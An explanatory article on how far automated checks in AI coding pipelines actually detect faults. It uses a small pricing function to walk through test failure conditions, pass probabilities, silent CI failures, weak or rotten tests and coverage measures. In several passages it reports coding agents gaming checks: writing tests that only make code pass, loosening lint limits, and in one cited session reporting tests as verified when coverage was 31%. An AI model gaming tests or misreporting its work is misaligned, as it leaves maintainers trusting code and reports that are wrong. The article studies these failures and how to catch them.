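# Do automated checks in AI coding pipelines detect the faults they are meant to catch?

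## What a passing check can tell you

An automated check is any program that can accept or reject a change to software without a person reading it. Examples include test suites, linters, type checkers, security scanners and language models set up to review code. Programmers have used checks for decades, but checks matter more now that AI models write much of the code and often the tests as well. When a check passes, the code may be sound, or it may contain a fault that this particular check could never have detected. The result looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the check works and, ideally, a measurement of how many faults it finds.

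### How AI-written code gets accepted

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools such as a compiler, a test runner and version control. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the outcome as input, and repeats this until it treats the task as complete. The result usually reaches the project as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the maintainers can merge or reject. The paper also cites a February 2026 count that found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of about 128,000 active repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub.

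GitHub sells an agent called Copilot coding agent. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), the agent runs the project's tests and linter and a set of security and quality tools on the code it has written, then tries to fix whatever they report before asking for review. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a developer's account on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, describes a more hand-built pipeline for an internal dashboard. Its type checker, linter and tests ran while the agent worked, and again in continuous integration (CI), the server that builds and tests each change on a clean machine. The agent wrote the entire test suite with little oversight.

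The table draws on that account and on GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025).

| Check | How it works | Faults it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Runs the code on chosen inputs and compares results | Wrong behaviour, including old behaviour that a change has broken |
| Type checker | Reads the code without running it | Values of the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs |
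| Linter | Matches source code against rules | Error-prone or hard-to-maintain code, such as overlong functions |
| Dependency rules | Inspect which modules import which | Code that reaches into a layer it should not use |
| Security scanner (CodeQL, Semgrep) | Analyses source code for dangerous patterns | Vulnerabilities |
| Advisory database | Looks up newly added libraries | Libraries with known vulnerabilities |
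| Secret scanner (GitLeaks) | Searches for strings that resemble credentials | API keys and tokens left in the code |
| AI reviewer | A language model reads the code under a prompt | Problems without a fixed pattern, such as duplicated logic or mishandled personal data |

A secret scanner will pass a function that gets every price wrong, and it will be working perfectly when it does.

Automated checks play a large part in whether agents' pull requests are merged. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) studied 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests from agents and found that failing tests were among the most common reasons they were not merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review.

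The tests may also come from the same model as the code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found test changes in 49.6% of the agent pull requests that changed the code under test. For merged pull requests in Java projects, Milanese and colleagues put the figure at 60.1% where an agent took part and 59.4% where they detected none. In that pooled comparison, agents changed tests about as often as people did.

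### Faults, failures and oracles

The example from here on is a small function that takes 10 off the total when the buyer is a member and the total is 100 or more, and otherwise returns the total unchanged.

```
def price(total, member):
    if member and total >= 100:
        return total - 10
    return total
```

Suppose the model had written `>` where the code has `>=`. The wrong symbol is a *fault*, a defect in the code. It does no harm until a member spends exactly 100 and pays 100 instead of 90. That wrong charge is a *failure*, the wrong behaviour that a fault causes when the code runs. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, call the step between the two an *error*, a wrong internal state of the running program. Here, the error is a condition that is false when it should be true. They also define the *oracle*, the person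 or mechanism that decides whether the program behaved correctly. In an automated test, the oracle is usually an assertion that contains an expected value, such as `price(100, True) == 90`.

A check can go wrong in two directions. A *missed fault* is a fault in code that the check passed; a *false alarm* is a rejection of, or warning about, code that is correct. The *detection rate* is the share of the faults present that the check reports. It always belongs to some population of faults, so a scanner with an excellent detection rate for leaked passwords can have a detection rate of zero for pricing mistakes. (Work on language models that retry against a test suite often calls a missed fault a "false positive", because it counts acceptance as the positive result. Security people use the same words for a false alarm.)

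### What has to happen for a test to fail

A test can run a faulty function and still pass. *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) lists four conditions a test must meet to reveal a fault, taken from a textbook by Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt. The test must reach the faulty code. Running that code must put the program into a wrong state. The wrong state must carry through to the final result. And the oracle must check the incorrect part of the result, which in an automated test means that an assertion compares it with the right value. These conditions are called reachability, infection, propagation and revealability, or RIPR.

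Now take a weak set of tests for `price`, which will go by the name Suite A:

```
def test_member():
    assert price(150, True) is not None

def test_non_member():
    assert price(50, False) is not None
```

Both calls reach the line with the `if`, but only the first evaluates the comparison with 100. In the second call `member` is false, so Python skips the comparison. If the comparison has the `>` fault, the first call still behaves correctly, because 150 passes under both versions. The second of the four conditions is therefore not met, and no assertion, however strict, would have caught the fault with those inputs.

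A different fault reaches the return value. If the model writes `total + 10` instead of `total - 10`, the test runs the faulty line, the state becomes wrong, and the function returns 160 instead of 140 for a member who spends 150. Suite A still passes because it only checks that the result is not `None`.

Suite A catches some faults. Deleting the last line of the function makes `price(50, False)` return `None`, so the second test fails. The suite would also fail if the code crashed. But its detection rate for wrong prices is zero, even though its two calls execute every line of the function, giving it 100% coverage (the share of code that tests execute).

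*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains that Ammann and Offutt separated the last two conditions because most of the final state can be wrong while the oracle checks only a part that happens to be right. If `price` also printed a receipt, a test could compare the returned number correctly without checking the receipt, which could show the wrong total.

Roughly the same conditions apply to checks that read code without running it. The scanner has to analyse the file and have a rule that matches the fault, and the pipeline has to be set to block the merge on that warning.

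### The possible meanings of a pass

Read backwards, the conditions give a list of explanations for a green result. The happy one is that there is no fault.

A check may also show no failure because it never ran. GitHub requires human approval before any CI workflow runs on its agent's pull requests, so no CI failures appear before then. GitHub also lets repository administrators turn off individual validation tools, for instance when CodeQL takes too long on a project.

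A check can also pass because it ran without reaching the fault. This seems to be common. Dipongkor and colleagues took 1,664 merged Python pull requests from agents, removed the agents' test changes, and ran the remaining tests. In 64.8% of the pull requests, those tests executed none of the changed lines. They could not fail by executing a fault in those lines, so a pass was evidence only about other code. The `>` fault is a similar case, except that the tests do reach the line, but never with an input that makes it misbehave.

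A test may also run the faulty code without checking the result. Milanese and colleagues counted test methods with no oracle, which fail only if the code throws an exception. These made up 6.4% of the test methods added by agent-supported pull requests, compared with 10.6% for human-authored ones. A test that makes its comparisons in a helper function counts as having no oracle, which inflates both figures. But any assertion counts as an oracle, so Suite A would count as having one. The share of tests that make no useful comparison could therefore be much higher than 6.4%, and the study does not measure it.

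Finally, the test may expect the wrong result. If a model reads the faulty code and writes `price(100, True) == 100`, the test passes because it expects the faulty output, and it will fail once somebody corrects the function. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* names this as one of two main risks of letting AI write tests without review, and the much harder one to deal with.

### How much a pass is worth

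How likely is it that code is faulty once it has passed? That depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the share of changes that are faulty before the check runs, and *d* the detection rate, here the share of faulty changes that the check rejects. Assume for the moment that there are no false alarms, so that every sound change passes. Then the passing changes consist of the faulty ones that slipped through, *p*(1 − *d*), and the sound ones, 1 − *p*. The faulty share among them is

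$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}$$

Of 1,000 changes with *p* = 30%, a figure chosen for illustration, 300 are faulty and 700 are sound. A check with *d* = 90% rejects 270 of the faulty changes, so 30 of the 730 that pass are faulty, or about 4%. With *d* = 20%, 240 of the 940 that pass are faulty, or about 26%. With *d* = 0, all 1,000 pass and 30% of them are faulty, the same share as before the check ran. Suite A has *d* = 0 if the only faults are wrong prices.

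Bertolino and Strigini derived the general version of this in 1996, for a program that has passed *T* independent tests. In the notation used here, (1 − *d*) becomes (1 − *d*)<sup>*T*</sup>, where *d* is now the chance that a single test rejects a faulty program. Adding tests shrinks this factor quickly if *d* is reasonably high. If *d* is zero, the factor stays at 1, so a thousand more tests like Suite A's would leave the 30% unchanged. Assuming independence is also optimistic for real suites, where tests often have the same author and miss the same faults.

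A worked example in their paper shows why *d* alone is not enough. Suppose that only 200 of 10,000 programs are fault-free, and that a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing the test procedure. About 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs pass, along with the 200 good ones, so the chance that a passing program is fault-free is 200 in 690, or 29%. This is far below the 95% one might infer from the procedure's 5% error rate, because so few of the programs were fault-free to begin with.

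A project's history does not directly show *p* for AI-written code. The nearest figure comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests from late 2024 to mid-2025 and used human annotators and a language model judge to verify which ones needed a later fix. Within 30 days, 4.5% did. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories and period. The 4.5% is best read as a lower bound, because it covers only changes that had already passed whatever checks and reviews the project had, and only faults that somebody noticed and repaired within a month.

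The formula also assumes that there are no false alarms. Bertolino and Strigini assume the same, because people normally find and correct a test that rejects correct behaviour. This assumption is too favourable to linters and AI reviewers. If a check wrongly rejects a share *a* of sound changes, the term 1 − *p* becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*), and a pass makes a fault less likely only when *d* is larger than *a*. A reviewer that rejects 20% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones leaves the faulty share at 30%.

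### When the agent retries until it passes

An agent does not stop at the first failure, and this changes the odds of seeing a pass much more than it changes what the pass is worth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the simplest case, in which a model makes *N* independent attempts at a task and submits one of those that the check accepts. The chance of ending up with correct code is

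$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

where *s* is the chance that an attempt passes and *a* (not the false-alarm rate above) is now the chance that it is correct and passes. The bracket is the chance that anything passes at all, and it climbs towards 1 as *N* grows. The fraction *a*/*s* does not contain *N*. It is the share of passing attempts that are correct, which is one minus the faulty share in the earlier formula.

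If 30% of attempts are faulty (*p*) and the check catches 90% of faults (*d*), one attempt has a 73% chance of passing, and three attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one pass. About 4% of the code that passes is still faulty. If the check catches only 20% of faults, that figure rises to about 26%. Allowing more attempts does not change either percentage.

Tasks differ in difficulty, though, so code that passes after many attempts is more likely to be faulty than code that passes early. On a hard task where 90% of attempts are faulty, the same 90% check leaves 47% of the passing code faulty, and a pass takes about five attempts on average instead of one or two. A pass that took many attempts therefore suggests that the task was hard. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, saw this effect on HumanEval, a benchmark of short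 programming tasks, using a larger set of hidden tests to expose the missed faults. When they added a penalty for accepting wrong code, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for weak models it could be zero. They tested 2024 models, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and would remain with better models.

Better models lower *p*, but they may also lower *d*. Iyengar reports that, on three sets of coding tasks, unit tests accept a larger share of the wrong solutions from more capable models. If that holds in ordinary projects, a detection rate measured on last year's model probably overstates the rate for this year's.

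Unlike the attempts in the formula, a real agent's attempts are not independent, because the agent reads the failure message and revises. The message can lead the agent to the fault, which makes later attempts better than earlier ones. But the agent may instead find a change that only makes the test pass, and many such changes would pass a suite like A.

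## Confirming that each check runs and can fail

The easiest way to find out whether a check's detection rate is zero is to give it an input it must reject and see whether it does. This test usually takes a few minutes and is worth doing before anyone estimates the rate. It exposes both checks that never run and checks that run but cannot fail.

### Breaking a line on purpose

To confirm that a test can fail, a developer can run it on a broken version of the code. Starting from a passing run, the developer breaks the line that the test should protect and runs the test again, expecting it to fail. The developer then restores the line and reruns the test, which should pass.

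One way to break `price` is to change `total - 10` to `total + 10`. Suite A still passes, which settles the matter for Suite A. With the assertion `price(150, True) == 140` added, pytest (a common Python test runner) reports this instead:

```
>       assert price(150, True) == 140
E       assert 160 == 140
```

When the run fails, the failure message should come from the assertion and contain the wrong value that the edit caused, here 160. A typo in the edit would also make the run fail, even with Suite A, because Python could not load the file.

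If the test still passes, it may be weak, or it may not be running the edited code. Python may be importing an installed copy of the package instead of the edited file, or a build tool may be reusing an old compiled version. Making the function raise an exception on its first line helps distinguish these cases. If the test passes even then, it is probably not running that code, and it would pass whatever an agent wrote there.

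*The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing*, a developer's blog post from May 2026, argues that this step matters more with agents. People who write a test usually have some failure in mind. An agent often reads the code and writes assertions that match what it already does, so the tests pass the first time and nobody sees them fail. The post recommends making the agent show each new test failing first. This advice is based on experience rather than measurement, but following it takes little effort. It is better to ask for the output of the failing run, since an agent's statement that the test failed is weaker evidence.

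Mutation testing automates the same idea by making many small breaks and running the tests on each.

### Testing a bug fix on the old code

A bug fix comes with a ready-made broken version, namely the code before the fix. The new test must fail on the old code and pass on the new. Suppose the main branch has `>` in `price`, and a second branch corrects it to `>=` and adds `test_boundary`, which expects a member who spends 100 to pay 90. On the second branch, with everything committed:

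```
git checkout main -- pricing.py    # old code, new test
pytest -k test_boundary            # must fail: 100, not 90
git checkout HEAD -- pricing.py    # the fix again
pytest -k test_boundary            # must pass
```

A test that used a total of 150 would pass both times. It might be a good test of something else, but the fault could return without making it fail.

The reason for the failure matters here too. If the fix also renamed the function, the new test would fail on the old code because the new name does not exist there, regardless of what the test asserts. Renaming the function in the old code before the first run avoids this.

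### Planting a violation for a linter or scanner

For a linter, plant a file that breaks one enabled rule. Put it where the agent puts its code, and run the exact command that the pipeline runs, because an editor plug-in may use different settings. This JavaScript function has too many parameters for any sensible limit:

```
export function planted(a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h) {
  return a + b + c + d + e + f + g + h;
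}
```

If ESLint, a widely used JavaScript linter, doesn't report `max-params` for a function with too many parameters, the most likely reason is that nobody enabled the rule. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* reports that limits on parameters, file length, function length and complexity were good at catching typical AI mistakes, but that ESLint's default preset enabled none of them.

A rule can also weaken after someone has tested it. The same developer allowed the agent to raise limits slightly where refactoring seemed unnecessary, and it often raised the complexity limit. A planted file that exceeds the original limit by one will reveal such a change, but the eight-parameter function above might not. Agents also create new folders. The dependency rules could not cover files outside the known folder structure, so the developer had to add a rule that every new file must sit inside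 it.

The next step is to check the exit code, because a tool can report the planted problem and still let the job pass. The exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero means success. ESLint returns zero if it finds only warnings, unless they exceed a maximum set in the command. The security scanner Semgrep's `scan` command returns zero even when it finds problems, unless it is run with `--error`.

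Planting an invented key in the right format can test a secret scanner. Keys copied from a vendor's documentation are a poor choice because some scanners are designed to ignore them.

### Trying to merge a failing change

A failed check does not necessarily stop a merge. One way to test this is to open a throwaway pull request with a failing test and see whether the merge button is available. On GitHub, a failed check blocks merging only if the project has marked it as required, and a job skipped because of a condition is reported as successful. Administrators may be able to override the block, so the trial should use an account with the same permissions as the people or agents who normally merge.

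A gate that combines many results also needs a test in which none of its cases can run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that passed for about two weeks while part of it checked nothing. The gate ran a set of detectors against stored sensor data. Nobody had initialised one of the databases in the gate's environment, so every case that read from it ended in an error. The gate dropped those cases and counted violations only among the rest. Neither of its two false-alarm checks ran, and only six of its eight consistency checks did. The gate found no violations and passed in 48 seconds. That run time looked healthy, but it was short only because so much of the work had not run.

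This mistake is easy to make. In Python, `all([])` is true, so a gate that requires all results to be good will pass when there are no results. Jeon's fix compares the number of cases that ran with the number defined, and adds a third result, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure. The next build failed on the same six out of eight that had been passing. Jeon wrote eleven regression tests for the new decision rule, and six of them failed on the old one. This is one author's account of a private system, so it doesn't show how common such gates are.

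### Passes that come from the pipeline

The table lists the usual ways in which a check passes without checking, and what each leaves in the logs.

| What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The runner found no tests | "collected 0 items", "[no test files]", or a test count far below the last run's |
| The runner skipped tests | A "skipped" count next to the passes |
| The job ignored an exit code | An error or failed test, followed by a successful job |
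| Configuration excluded some files | A low file count, if the tool prints one |
| The job counted a time-out or crash as a pass | No final summary, or a report left over from an earlier run |
| A retry hid an intermittent failure | Several attempts at one test or job, with only the last one green |
| A mock replaced the code under test | Nothing |
| The test has no assertion, or never reaches it | Nothing |
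| The assertion is always true | Usually nothing |

Pytest returns an error if it finds no tests, while Go's test command prints "[no test files]" for a package with none and exits successfully. Shell scripts can also hide a failed exit code. The command `pytest | tee log.txt` saves a copy of the output, but unless the script sets `pipefail`, the shell takes the exit code from `tee`, which nearly always succeeds. Adding `|| true` to a command deliberately discards its failure.

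*On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) examines *silent failures*, jobs that report success without completing all their work. Because these failures often leave no trace in the logs, the researchers used how often developers reran successful jobs as a proxy. They collected 142,387 jobs from 81 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. Developers had rerun 11% of the successful jobs, and more than 35% of those reruns came over 24 hours later. With other factors held constant, the odds of a rerun were 89% higher for testing jobs and 49% higher for static analysis jobs than for deployment and release jobs.

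The 11% could overestimate or underestimate silent failures. TELUS engineers confirmed that they rerun successful jobs when they suspect a silent failure, but some of those jobs may have been fine. Silent failures that nobody noticed would not have led to a rerun.

Aïdasso and colleagues also sorted 92 public reports of silent failures by cause, using the issue tracker of GitLab, a code-hosting and CI platform. The largest groups were lost or outdated output files (26 reports), caching errors (21) and ignored exit codes (17). Another 7 reports involved skipped scripts, 7 involved security scans that failed inside a successful job, and 3 involved ignored test failures. These are counts of complaints, so they do not show how often each problem occurs. Some fixes are small. Adding `set -e` makes a shell script stop at the first command that fails, and a scanner may only need a missing library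 installed. A more general remedy is a later step that opens the test report and fails the build if the report is missing or contains failures, which works even when the test job has lost its exit code.

Projects also knowingly ignore failures. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 12% of the builds had "actively ignored failures". The overall result of such a build does not show whether every check in it passed.

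Retries are harder to judge. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites a study of Travis CI, an online build service, in which developers restarted 1.72% of builds, and 46.77% of the restarted builds went from failing to passing. Some of these failures came from network trouble and limits of the service, and retrying is a reasonable response to those. But a fault that depends on timing can also disappear on a retry. If such a fault makes a test fail in one run out of five, a single run rejects the code 20% of the time. A pipeline that allows three attempts and accepts any pass rejects the code only if all three fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Keeping the result of the first attempt at least preserves evidence of a failure that a later pass would hide.

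### Assertions that never run

The last three rows of the table are the awkward ones, because the test really does run and the log looks normal. This test is an example:

```
def test_members():
    for total in load_totals("members.csv"):
        assert price(total, True) == total - 10
```

If a test's assertions are inside a loop over the contents of a file, and the file is empty, the loop body never executes and the test passes. In *Rotten Green Tests*, Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2018) gave that name to tests that pass and contain assertions but execute none of them. Smoke tests are different because they have no assertions by design and only check that the code does not crash. The paper's main example came from Pharo, a programming language and environment descended from Smalltalk. A test wrote a list to a text stream, split the resulting text and compared each piece with the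 original. The programmer had misunderstood how streams work, so the text was always empty and there were no pieces to compare. Somebody reported this in February 2013, but somebody else closed the report without changing anything, and the test was still there at the end of 2017.

To find more of them, the researchers built a tool called DrTest. It checks each test's code for an assertion, either directly in the test or in a helper function, then runs the test and records whether any assertion executes. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019), a later conference paper, applied a refined version of the tool to 19,905 tests from mature Pharo projects and reported 294 of them, about 1.5%, as rotten. Some of those were false alarms, such as tests deliberately written to run an assertion only under certain conditions.

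Rotten tests occur in other languages too. *RTj* (2019), which presents a similar tool for Java, reports 427 rotten tests in 26 open-source projects, 111 of them in a single project. It counts any passing test with at least one assertion that did not execute. The largest group, with 253 tests, had context-dependent assertions, such as ones inside an `if` whose condition was false. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) also reports rotten tests in Python, and bugs that rotten tests had hidden in both Pharo and Python code.

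These studies predate modern coding agents, so their rates do not carry over to agent-written tests, but their methods do. *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) describes building the detection into a popular C++ test framework, so that projects don't need an extra tool or changes to their tests. If a framework lacks this feature, running a coverage tool on the test files themselves will show that the assertion in `test_members` never ran.

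### Weak and missing assertions in agents' tests

The best available figures on agents' assertions differ widely, but they measure different things. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had a weak oracle or none. The Java study by Milanese and colleagues found that 6.4% of test methods had no oracle.

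Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Banik and colleagues searched the added lines for assertion patterns. They counted a change as weak if it only checked that a value exists, only made true-or-false checks without comparing values, only checked that a mock received a call, or only compared output with a saved snapshot. Suite A would count as weak by this measure, but not in the Java study. The 80.2% also includes edits to existing files. If an agent changes only the setup code in a file full of good assertions, the change counts as weak because the added lines contain no assertions.

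New files avoid that second problem. Among these, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so the ranking may have changed since, and they include no human comparison group. An oracle classified as strong may still compare the wrong value, and neither study broke the code to see whether the tests would fail.

Agents also edit existing tests and may remove assertions, although a removed assertion is easy to spot in a diff. Milanese and colleagues found that 0.79% of the test methods modified in agent-supported pull requests lost their oracle, compared with 0.49% in human-authored ones. The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may have been assertions moved into helper functions, so the researchers did not conclude that agents weaken tests more often than people do.

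A mock is a stand-in that returns a preset value, usually in place of something slow or external such as a payment service. It becomes a problem when it replaces the code under test:

```
def test_price():
    with patch("pricing.price", return_value=140):
        assert pricing.price(150, True) == 140
```

This test passes whatever the real `price` does. *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* cites a study in which agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% for people. Most of those mocks may well be legitimate, so the figures do not show how many tests are like this one. The post also describes tests that compute the expected value with the same helper function as the code under test, so an error in the helper changes the expected and actual values in the same way. Deliberately breaking a line in `price` or in the shared helper exposes these mistakes, because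 the test still passes.

### Vacuous passes in formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every allowed input, instead of testing a few. But a property can be *vacuously* true, meaning that it holds only because no allowed input meets its condition. Suppose the property is "if the buyer is a member and the total is at least 100, the result is the total minus 10", but someone has configured the verifier to assume totals between 0 and 99. No allowed total reaches 100, so the check would pass even if the function added 10 instead of subtracting it.

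A deliberate failure can also show whether the condition a proof assumes ever occurs. If the conclusion is changed to something impossible, such as "the result is both 1 and 2", and the verifier still reports success, the condition never occurs. Another way to find out is to ask the tool for one input that satisfies the condition.

### How little one caught fault proves

Deleting the last line of `price` makes Suite A fail, so someone who tested the suite only that way might assume it also catches wrong prices. The planted fault should therefore resemble the faults that matter, which for this function are a wrong amount or a wrong boundary.

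Even a well-chosen fault shows only that the check can fail, not how often it detects faults. Measuring that rate requires many faults. A single success does not rule out a very poor rate, because a check that detects 5% of faults will still catch a randomly planted one in one trial out of twenty. Separate work later found a detector in Jeon's system that was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points because of a rounding quirk elsewhere. It had been giving the expected result but would have missed a slightly smaller signal.

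A missed fault is much stronger evidence than a caught one. If someone plants a wrong price and the check runs and passes, that one result is enough to conclude that the check cannot be relied on for that fault, and that any earlier pass was no evidence that the code was free of it.

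## Coverage measures and what they leave out

Planting a fault tests one line at a time. A coverage tool measures the whole program at once, but it records only which parts ran during the tests.

### Computing coverage on the price function

Coverage measures differ in what they count. *Statement coverage* is the share of executable statements that at least one test runs. The body of `price` has three statements, the `if` and the two returns. *Branch coverage* counts the outcomes of each decision, so the `if` contributes two, true and false. *Condition coverage* counts the outcomes of each condition within a decision, so `member` and `total >= 100` contribute two each, for a total of four.

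*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For every condition, the tests must include two cases that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) notes that the aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for its most critical class of airborne software.

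The table shows these measures for Suite A, whose two calls are `price(150, True)` and `price(50, False)`. The last column adds a third call, which also has only an `is not None` assertion.

| Measure | Items in `price` | Suite A | Suite A plus `price(50, True)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 3 statements | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Branch | 2 outcomes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Condition | 4 outcomes | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
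| MC/DC | 2 conditions | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Suite A never makes `total >= 100` false, because its second call skips the comparison. (For MC/DC, the table treats a skipped condition as unchanged. A stricter version of the rule would also need `price(150, False)`.)

With the third call, the suite scores 100% on all four measures and still accepts any wrong price. None of these measures requires a test with a total of exactly 100, so the suite would miss the `>` fault even if it checked for exact expected values. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) used four language models to generate 14,320 tests for complex Java functions and found that the models often left out unusual inputs. Among the tests that ran, null inputs appeared in 34.8% of the cases that called for them, and negative numbers in 23.8%.

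For pull requests, the most useful figure is often *diff coverage*, which counts only added or modified lines:

$$\text{diff coverage} = \frac{\text{changed lines that ran}}{\text{changed lines that ran} + \text{changed lines that did not}}$$

Suppose `price` used to contain only `return total`, and an agent added the two lines for the discount. If the only existing test calls `price(50, False)`, it runs the `if` line but not `return total - 10`, so diff coverage is 50%. If the project's tests previously ran 9,000 of 10,000 lines, overall coverage would fall from 90% to 89.99%. Diff coverage also misses deleted lines, because they are no longer in the code to be counted.

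### What low and high coverage establish

Low coverage is firm evidence of a gap in the tests. If no test executes `return total - 10`, an agent could replace it with `return 0` and the test results would not change. This holds only if the coverage report includes every test run. If integration tests run in a separate job, lines that only they reach will look uncovered until someone merges the two reports.

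Existing tests often miss the lines that agents change. Dipongkor and colleagues found that these tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in agents' merged Java pull requests and 27.0% in Python. Where the agent had also changed tests, the test changes raised average diff coverage, the share of changed lines that tests run, from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. However, most of these pull requests showed no gain. About three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain had added new tests, but those tests ran other code.

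Test coverage was weakest for error handling. In the try-catch category, tests missed 81.0% of the added Python lines and 86.0% of the added Java lines, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

High coverage shows only that the code ran on some inputs and, if the tests passed, that it didn't crash on them in a way the tests would detect. Rahman and colleagues switched off the assertions in the test suites of eleven Java projects and measured the share of artificial faults that the tests still detected. Coverage stayed exactly the same because the tests still made the same calls. In commons-cli, a command-line library, the share of faults detected fell from 90.6% to 48.6%. Across the eleven projects, the suites without assertions detected between 10.0% and 59.6% of the faults, mainly ones that caused exceptions.

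### Why a model can easily meet a coverage target

A test can raise coverage just by calling the code. Assertions usually don't increase coverage, and each one gives the test another way to fail. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool at Meta that keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. A test that asserts `is not None` can meet all three conditions. A test that asserts an exact value fails, and is discarded, if the model got the value wrong or if the value is right but the code is faulty. Such a filter therefore favours weak assertions.

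*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a real counterpart to Suite A. A model prompted for high line and branch coverage generated tests for one short Java problem that reached 100% on both, but the tests detected only 4% of the small faults that a tool then introduced. This case was chosen as an illustration, so the score isn't typical.

Sometimes the model doesn't meet the coverage target. *SCATE* (2026) describes a session in which Gemini CLI, a coding agent, reported its tests as "generated and verified" when branch coverage was 31%. Coverage figures should therefore come from the coverage tool, not the agent's summary.

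A coverage figure should come from a run in which every test passed, because a test with a wrong assertion can fail and still add coverage, as Shi and colleagues point out. Average coverage can also mislead if it leaves out suites that did not run. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), the suites from DeepSeek models that ran came close to 100% line coverage, but for 75% to 93% of the classes, the generated suite did not run properly.

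### Checked coverage

*Checked coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2013) proposes a measure that depends on assertions as well as execution. The measure, also called checked coverage, counts a statement only if it influenced a value that some assertion examined. The tool records a run of the test suite and works backwards from each assertion. It marks the statements that produced the asserted value, the statements that decided whether those ran, and so on. The result is called a *dynamic backward slice*. Checked coverage is the number of marked statements divided by the number that could appear in a slice.

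In one small example, a function returns the larger of two numbers and also counts its own calls. With one test containing one assertion, four of the function's six statements affect what the test compares, so coverage by this measure is 67%. Of the other two statements, one never ran, and the other, the call counter, ran but didn't affect anything the test compared.

In seven open-source Java projects, checked coverage was always lower than statement coverage. In Commons Lang, a library of helper functions, checked coverage was 73% and statement coverage was 99%. In the date library Joda-Time, they were 50% and 81%. For a parser class in another project, checked coverage was zero and statement coverage was 83%, because the only test in the main suite that ran the parser ignored its results.

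Schuler and Zeller acknowledge that weak or nonsensical assertions can inflate checked coverage, which is the measure's main weakness. Adding one assertion that the parser's result was not null raised checked coverage from zero to 65%. Suite A has 100% checked coverage because each `is not None` check depends on the returned value, and all three statements help determine that value.

Computing this measure took from about ten minutes to two hours per project, for test suites that normally finished in under 40 seconds. Today, the tooling is a larger obstacle than the computing time. Rahman and colleagues tried a 2021 Java slicer on their eleven projects and got no result on three. In the six projects with enough usable data, 19% of the branch outcomes that the slicer counted as checked could be reversed without any test failing.

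Their own tool, Veritas, reverses the outcomes directly instead of using slicing. For each outcome the tests covered, it forces the condition to come out the other way and reruns the tests that reached it. If a test fails because of the change, the outcome counts as checked. Of 32,944 covered outcomes, 79.8% were checked, 18.2% could be reversed without causing a test to fail, and the rest were unresolved. Even among methods with every outcome covered, a third had at least one outcome whose reversal no test caught.

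Some of those reversals are harmless. The researchers inspected 22 of them and found eight that did not change the relevant result. Another eleven needed a different input, and only two needed a better assertion on an existing one. A version of Suite A with exact values shows why inputs matter so much:

```
assert price(150, True) == 140
assert price(50, False) == 50
```

If `member` is forced to be true in the second call, the result is still 50 because the total is below 100. The suite would therefore still pass if the code gave the discount to non-members. Adding `assert price(150, False) == 150` catches this fault but does not change statement, branch or condition coverage.

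### The oracle gap

Another way to find code that runs without proper checks is to compare coverage with the mutation score, the share of small deliberate changes to the code that make a test fail. Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the *oracle gap*:

$$\text{oracle gap} = \text{coverage} - \text{mutation score}$$

Take four changes to `price`: `>=` becomes `>`, `and` becomes `or`, `-` becomes `+`, and the last line disappears. Suite A fails only on the last, so its mutation score is 25% and its oracle gap is 75 percentage points. A *covered oracle gap* uses only changes to lines that ran, so that untested code doesn't lower the mutation score. (Some researchers also use "oracle gap" for a single statement that runs without influencing an assertion.)

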